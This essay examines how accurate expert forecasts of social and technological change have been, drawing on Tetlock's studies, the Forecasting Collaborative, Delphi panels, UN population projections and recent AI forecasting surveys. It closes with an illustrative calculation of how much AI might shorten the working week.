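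Tetlock and colleagues stress that the evidence is thin. They chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on their forecasts for those three.

Nobody has a comparable long-range test for social trends, but there is a good short-range one. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, invited social scientists to predict 12 American measures month by month, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarization and several kinds of racial and gender bias. The teams received about three years of past data. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the results for 86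 teams that forecast the year from May 2020, and for 120 teams that forecast the last six months of that period with newer data.

The organizers measured each team's error against the typical month-to-month change in the past data:

scaled error = average miss of the forecast ÷ average monthly change before the forecast.

A score of 1 means the forecast missed by about as much as the measure normally moved in a month. In the first round, the teams' average scores ranged from about 1 for the easiest measure to nearly 6 for the hardest. The organizers then compared the teams with 802 members of the public and with three mechanical methods: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which drifts at random from the latest value.

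Social scientists beat the public on four of the 12 measures and tied on the other eight. They beat all three mechanical methods on one measure in the first round and on five in the second. On polarization in the second round, a straight-line forecast had about half the error of the social scientists' forecasts.

The pandemic made the year unusual, which helps to explain the large errors. It doesn't explain how the forecasters compared with the public and with straight-line projections, because all the forecasts were for the same year. A more serious limit is that the forecasts covered only twelve months, and predicting noisy survey data over a year takes a different skill from judging where a society will be in 30 years.

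Teams did slightly better if they had members who had published on the topic or entered earlier forecasting contests, or if they used simpler statistical models rather than complicated ones. About half of the teams used only theory or intuition, and in the first round those teams were no more accurate than the public. The teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

### Why the forecasters were so sure

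Agreement among experts is evidence when their errors are independent, but a shared theory can make them all wrong in the same direction. In Tetlock's long-range data, the average of many forecasts beat most of the individual forecasters, and averaging helped most at 25 years. But if 100 forecasters each make a personal error of about 10 points in a random direction, and a shared theory puts them all 10 points too high, averaging cuts the personal error to about 1 point and leaves the shared 10. The panel can agree closely and still be wrong, much as the sociologists were about religion.

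Delphi's organizers kept outspoken panelists from dominating the others, but they did not remove the pressure to agree. Of the 82 participants in 1964, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. A decade later, RAND published a critical analysis of the method, which found that laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable from experts' and that the apparent consensus owed much to group suggestion. People shown a median move towards it whether or not they have learned anything.

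In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher reviewed fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He used the term **assumption drag** for the habit of keeping old assumptions after the data have changed. The American demographers of 1945 kept assuming that birth rates would fall, and Daniel Seligman did the same in 1954 with working hours. The habit is easy to fall into because a few unusual years often are just a temporary break in a trend. Forecasters also borrow from one another. Someone who forecasts electricity demand needs a population figure and will usually take a published one, so an outdated birth rate can remain in forecasts by people who have never examined it.

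The Forecasting Collaborative's data give a rough idea of how much less accurate forecasts are when they rely on old information. Teams that entered both rounds forecast the same six months twice, in spring 2020 and again in autumn. Their average scaled error fell from 2.54 to 1.99, about a fifth. Teams that first joined in autumn did just as well as those that had revised an earlier forecast, so the newer data seem to have mattered more than the practice.

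Forecasters got little feedback on their accuracy. Albright's judges scored Kahn and Wiener's list 35 years after the book came out, too late for them to learn from the results. Peter OBrien concluded in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* that the Delphi method had still not been shown to be valid after 25 years of wide use. Luu found that the poor forecasters hardly ever examined their past errors. Kurzweil kept the same method from book to book, and moved his date for unlimited life expectancy from 2011 to 2029.

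**Rewards for definite claims.** *How accurate are your forecasts* (Hines, 2009) describes a project on the year 2025 that 18 large organizations paid for. They understood why forecasters prefer to give a range but still insisted on a single best guess. Buyers of popular books probably want the same, as the two million copies sold of *The Population Bomb* suggest.

Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether specialists exaggerate the dangers that make their specialty important. Contrary to their expectation, experts on nuclear weapons overestimated the spread of those weapons less than the other forecasters did. But Tetlock had promised everyone anonymity, which removed the reward for a striking claim, so the result is good evidence of what specialists privately believed but weaker evidence of what they would have said on television.

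**Small chances that add up.** If a trend has a 3 percent chance of breaking in any one year, the chance that it breaks at some point in 33 years is

1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 63 percent.

Most of Tetlock's forecasters raised their probability estimates too little as the forecast period lengthened. Kahn and Wiener knew that change becomes more likely over longer periods, and wrote that several decades would likely bring at least one historical turning point, and probably several. They still called a hundred separate innovations very likely. Like Arthur Campbell, they acknowledged uncertainty in general but did not adjust their numbers for it.

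### How far the record applies to forecasts about AI

Forecasts of AI's capabilities belong to computing, the field where long-range forecasts have been most accurate. Computing had a sustained, measurable trend in 1967, and AI has several now. Kay's point about electronics also fits recent experience, since most of the forecasts that Benjamin Todd scored were too conservative. Kahn and Wiener's 45 percent is therefore a poor guide to whether AI models will reach a given benchmark score next year.

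This record is a better guide to forecasts of what AI will do to work, politics or family life, though it probably makes them look more accurate than they are, because Wise found that forecasts of effects did worse than forecasts of machines. Skill at predicting AI progress may not carry over to predicting its effects, just as specialists on borders forecast no better than generalists despite knowing the subject. The Forecasting Collaborative suggests a simple test. Before we trust a detailed forecast of how AI will change life satisfaction or polarization next year, its author should have predicted that measure more accurately than a straight-line extrapolation did.

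Unlike the forecasters of the 1960s, some of today's AI forecasters publish probabilities and dates, and revise them within months instead of decades. The AI Futures Project even reported how badly its own model had missed the latest measurements. Short horizons also help, because someone who makes a forecast for 2028 will see the result while still making forecasts.

AI systems can now make forecasts too, but they are hard to test. The tournament's organizers asked about the future because people who "predict" the past already know what else happened. A language model has likewise read a great deal about the years before its training ended, so only its forecasts of later events are a fair test. Developers also replace their models so quickly that none will still be in use when its ten-year forecasts come due, so only a method of using such models can build up a long record.

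Even a good forecasting record is weak evidence about the chance of a drastic change. In 1997 Tetlock's specialists on nuclear weapons gave nuclear war a 5 percent chance within ten years, and the other forecasters gave it 13 percent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Had one come in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse on the most important event of the period, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. In quiet years, people who dismiss a drastic change score best, whether the change was nearly impossible or only unlikely. Forecasters who have rightly expected small social effects from AI so far have earned trust about ordinary years, but their scores are little evidence of how likely a sudden break is.

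## Forecasting practices that reduce these errors

Many of the failed forecasts depended on a step that the forecasters never quantified. Keynes did not say how strongly people would trade higher pay for free time, and Berger did not say why Western Europe should be a good guide to the rest of the world. Forecasters have since developed ways to write such steps down, so that others can question them at the start and check them later. Good evidence supports some of these practices, while others are sensible but almost untested.

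### Separate rates for separate groups

When groups within a population change at different speeds, their shares of the population shift, and so does the average rate, as in the two-group model of religious and secular families. Forecasters can correct for this by forecasting each group with its own rates and adding up the results.

AI adoption has the same problem. Todd estimated that people did 5.7 percent of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025. Suppose a tenth of workers used it for 30 percent of their tasks and everyone else used it for 3 percent, which gives that total. Suppose also that the heavy users double their use each year until it reaches 100 percent of their tasks, while the others increase theirs by 30 percent a year.

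| Share of tasks done with AI | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 30% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone else | 3% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Total | 5.7% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| First year's growth in the total, extended | 5.7% | 9.5% | 15.9% | 26.5% |

A forecaster who saw only the total would be right for two years and then more than ten points too high.

Splitting a population into groups works well when forecasters can measure each group's rates, as demographers can for age groups, but badly when they have to guess the rates, as Galiani and Sosa's conflicting results for the United States showed. A split is probably worth making only if the groups' rates differ by more than the error in measuring them.

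### Forecasting each link separately

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review of the field (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), separates technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A year earlier, the median date for full automation was 2164. An estimate that moves 48 years in one year is little more than a guess, but a survey that asked only about "advanced AI" would have hidden this instability.

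In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of its economic effects. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents first estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

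The median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of 2.5 percent overall, slightly above official forecasts. With rapid AI progress, economists expected 3.5 percent growth and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with about half of that fall due to AI.

Asking in two steps also shows where people disagree. Suppose two economists agree that rapid progress would add 2 percentage points to growth, but one gives it a 10 percent chance and the other 40 percent. Their forecasts differ by 0.6 points. If two others both give it a 25 percent chance, but one thinks it would add nothing and the other 6 points, their forecasts differ by 1.5 points. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed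 about how soon it would arrive. If so, better AI benchmark scores will not bring their forecasts into agreement.

### Stating the expected response

The famine forecasters considered how farmers and governments might respond, but they never turned those expectations into predictions that others could check. If the Paddocks had predicted that India's wheat harvest would grow by no more than 3 percent a year until 1975, anyone could have seen by 1970 that it was growing by about 10 percent.

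Some AI surveys now ask about policy responses directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Karger and colleagues asked how six policies would change growth and employment. Sarma and colleagues want more such conditional questions, because telling a policymaker that an event has a 20 percent chance is of little use without saying which decisions would change that chance.

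Nobody has shown that conditional forecasts are accurate. A forecast of what a job guarantee would do can't be scored unless a government introduces one. Even when the condition is met, a correct forecast may not show the policy's effect. If governments restrict AI mostly after serious accidents, there will be more harm in years with restrictions, and a forecaster could correctly predict that pattern while believing that restrictions reduce harm. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

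### Comparing a forecast with no change

A forecast adds information only if it beats the assumption that nothing will change. The test is easy to run:

relative error = miss of the forecast ÷ miss of a no-change forecast.

Below 1, the forecaster knew something useful. Above 1, she would have done better to copy the latest figure.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple predictions that nothing would change or that past trends would continue, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical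 individual's and probably beat the no-change prediction, but it didn't beat the trend prediction.

The errors went in both directions. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of the gold-medal score it reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Both groups expected far more carbon capture and much cheaper green hydrogen than the world had in 2024.

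A different survey lets us make the comparison for both AI's capabilities and its social effects. Its 421 participants, most of them early in their AI careers, made forecasts for the end of 2025. The first three number columns come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the formula gives the last one.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Relative error |
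|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.02 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.27 |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 |
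| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7.9 |

The forecasters were more accurate than a no-change forecast on every benchmark and on revenue. On public opinion, the only social effect in the table, their error was about eight times that of the no-change forecast. This result comes from one question about a tiny percentage, and many participants may have just typed a round number. But it fits the older evidence that forecasts of a technology's effects are worse than forecasts of the technology itself.

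A no-change forecast is easy to beat when a series is moving fast. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best SWE-bench score to 71.7 percent around the time the survey opened, and if the no-change forecast uses that score, the relative error for the benchmark rises to 0.77. For steep trends, a forecast that extends the trend is a fairer baseline.

### Probabilities, error bands and population

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz wanted forecasters to publish the likely size of their errors. In 1981 he argued that demographers cannot be blamed for missing a turn twenty years ahead, any more than geologists can be blamed for failing to predict an earthquake, but that they are responsible for telling the public how wrong they may be. In *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (1984), he described how official agencies avoided this duty. Agencies said their figures only showed the consequences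 of certain assumptions, and left readers to treat them as forecasts. They often published several series of projections and let readers choose, but Keyfitz wrote that a reader who picks the one with the most welcome result might as well pick a random number.

High and low projections can't be scored unless they come with probabilities. The 1980 census counted 226.5 million Americans, inside Campbell's range of 215 to 262 million. But he never said how likely the population was to fall within that range, so one hit doesn't show whether the range was well chosen.

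UN demographers now attach probabilities to their population forecasts. They fit a statistical model to every country's fertility history and use it to simulate thousands of possible futures. They do the same for life expectancy and, since 2024, for migration. They then run the cohort-component calculation on each simulated future, and the probability of an event is the share of simulations in which it happens. *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent probability that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. The UN attributes the change to unexpectedly fast declines in fertility in some of the most populous countries.

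So large a shift looks like an admission that the earlier range was wrong, but a good forecaster can also change her mind this much. If her probabilities are accurate, a peak follows in 80 percent of the cases in which she arrives at 80 percent. She can therefore get there from 30 percent with a chance of at most

0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 37.5 percent,

because otherwise peaks would happen more often than her first forecast allowed. A shift with a chance of up to three in eight is weak evidence of a mistake. The probability is also very sensitive. World population is nearly flat in the last decades of these projections, so a small cut in fertility turns slow growth into slow decline. The UN's medium projection for 2100 fell by only about 9 percent, from 11.2 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.2 billion in 2024.

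The revisions have all been downward, which is more worrying. The projection for 2100 fell from 11.2 billion to 10.9 in 2019, 10.4 in 2022 and 10.2 in 2024. New data should raise a good forecast about as often as lower it, so three cuts in a row suggest that the UN's demographers have been expecting too many births. Their 20th-century projections for 2000 were too high as well.

The best direct test of such ranges is to fit the model only to data up to an earlier year, then compare its projections with what happened. Adrian Raftery and colleagues, who developed the UN's method, did this in 2012. They fitted the model to data from 1950 to 1990, projected 1990 to 2010, and found that about the right share of outcomes fell inside the ranges. That supports 20-year ranges for single countries. It is much weaker evidence for ranges for the world in 2100, because the forecasts for different countries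 can all err in the same direction, as can forecasters who share a theory. If the errors for 100 equally large countries have a correlation of only 0.2, the typical error in the total is more than four times as large as if they were unrelated.

The evidence is broader for shorter-term questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, over periods ranging from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as forecast, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

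Calibration alone would reward very wide ranges, so forecasters also need a score that penalizes width. For a range meant to hold half the time, the standard interval score is

score = width of the range + 4 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it,

and lower is better. Suppose one person says that AI will help with 9 to 27 percent of work hours, and another says 15 to 19 percent. If the answer is 20 percent, they score 18 and 8, and the bolder forecast wins. If it is 30 percent, they score 30 and 48.

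### Expert panels on AI's social effects

The largest effort to collect such forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy who answer questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For many questions, panelists give a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25 and a 75 percent chance of falling below. The median answers include:

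| Measure | When surveyed | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship daily | 6% | 15% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 7% |

The panel can't yet show whether experts are good at this, because those answers can't be checked until 2030. Even the starting point for work hours is uncertain. Panelists saw a figure of 2 percent, which the original researchers later revised to a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent (4.1 is the midpoint). A panelist who imagined a ninefold rise was therefore forecasting closer to a fourfold one. At a steady rate of growth from 4.1 percent, the share would have been about 5.4 percent at the end of 2025. That is close to Todd's 5.7 percent, but the error in the baseline is larger than the difference between the two figures.

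Nearly all the results so far concern capability, and the experts underestimated it. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best 2026 score on a set of hard programming problems was 14 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33 percent, which they had forecast for 2030. In spring 2026, they expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR had already reported 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

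The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and 20 percent by 2030. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate that implies about a 9 percent chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and 19 percent by the end of 2030, almost exactly the experts' numbers. Some skeptics cited this record. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) puts the proof at 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer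 Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

Past frequencies are a good guide until the process that produced them changes. The simple rule was based on a period when only people did mathematics, and applying it more carefully would not have shown that the period was ending.

Question wording can also distort the scores. Some panelists gave low probabilities because a Millennium Prize takes at least two years to award after publication, so their estimates partly reflected the award process.

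A good record on short-range forecasts doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its calibration.

### A worked forecast: AI and the working week

The following forecast is an illustration of the method, and its numbers are assumptions. It estimates how much AI shortens a 36-hour week:

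cut in the week = 36 hours × share of workers who use AI × share of hours each user saves × share of saved time taken as time off.

If half of workers use AI, those users save 10 percent of their hours, and they take a fifth of the time saved as time off, the average 36-hour week falls by 36 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes. If users save 50 percent of their hours, it falls by 1.8 hours.

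The panel's numbers allow a rough check. If AI assists 18 percent of work hours in 2030 and saves a quarter of that time, and workers take a fifth of the saved time off, the workweek shortens by 19 minutes.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a 10 percent change in any one of them has the same effect on the result. The assumption with the widest plausible range therefore matters most. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

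| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Cut in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI | 16% | 50% | 90% | 7 to 39 minutes |
| Hours each user saves | 3% | 10% | 50% | 6 to 108 minutes |
| Saved time taken off | 0% | 20% | 40% | 0 to 43 minutes |

The low figure for use is Gallup's share of daily users, and the low figure for savings is what Danish chatbot users reported. The 40 percent is Seligman's old estimate, and the other high figures are guesses about much better agents. Time saved has by far the widest range, so forecasters should put most of their effort into estimating it.

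The share of saved time that users take off is harder to measure, and if it is zero, hours won't fall, whatever the other two are. A fifth of the Danish savings is 0.6 percent of hours. The Danish records could rule out only effects of more than about 1 percent, so they can't distinguish a share of zero from a share of a fifth. If users saved 10 percent of their hours and took a fifth of that off, their hours would fall by 2 percent, which records of that quality should detect.

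The average can also hide who benefits. Suppose only a tenth of workers use AI and each saves half their hours. The average cut is still 22 minutes a week, but those workers get 3.6 hours and everyone else gets nothing.

The no-change comparison could mislead here, because American hours per worker were already falling by about 0.2 percent a year after 1950. On a 36-hour week, that is about four minutes a year, or 20 minutes in five years. National statistics could therefore show the predicted cut even if AI had no effect, so testing the forecast requires comparing AI users with similar workers who don't use it.

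Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance, meaning observable results that would force a forecaster to revise. For this forecast they could be:

- **Time saved.** If employers' records show typical users saving more than 25 percent of their hours, the central estimate rises to 54 minutes.
- **Time off.** If payroll data show no difference in hours between heavy users and similar workers even when savings exceed 10 percent, the share taken off is close to zero.
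- **The response.** The central estimate assumes that most employers fill the saved time with other work. If unions in several countries win shorter weeks for whole industries, that assumption has failed.

None of these triggers would catch the largest possible error. The formula assumes that people who save time keep their jobs. If employers dismissed a tenth of their workers and everyone else still worked 36 hours, average hours per worker would not change, but total hours of work would fall by a tenth. A forecaster who thinks of job losses can easily add a term for them, but can't do the same for a change nobody has imagined, and testing the existing assumptions more thoroughly won't reveal it.
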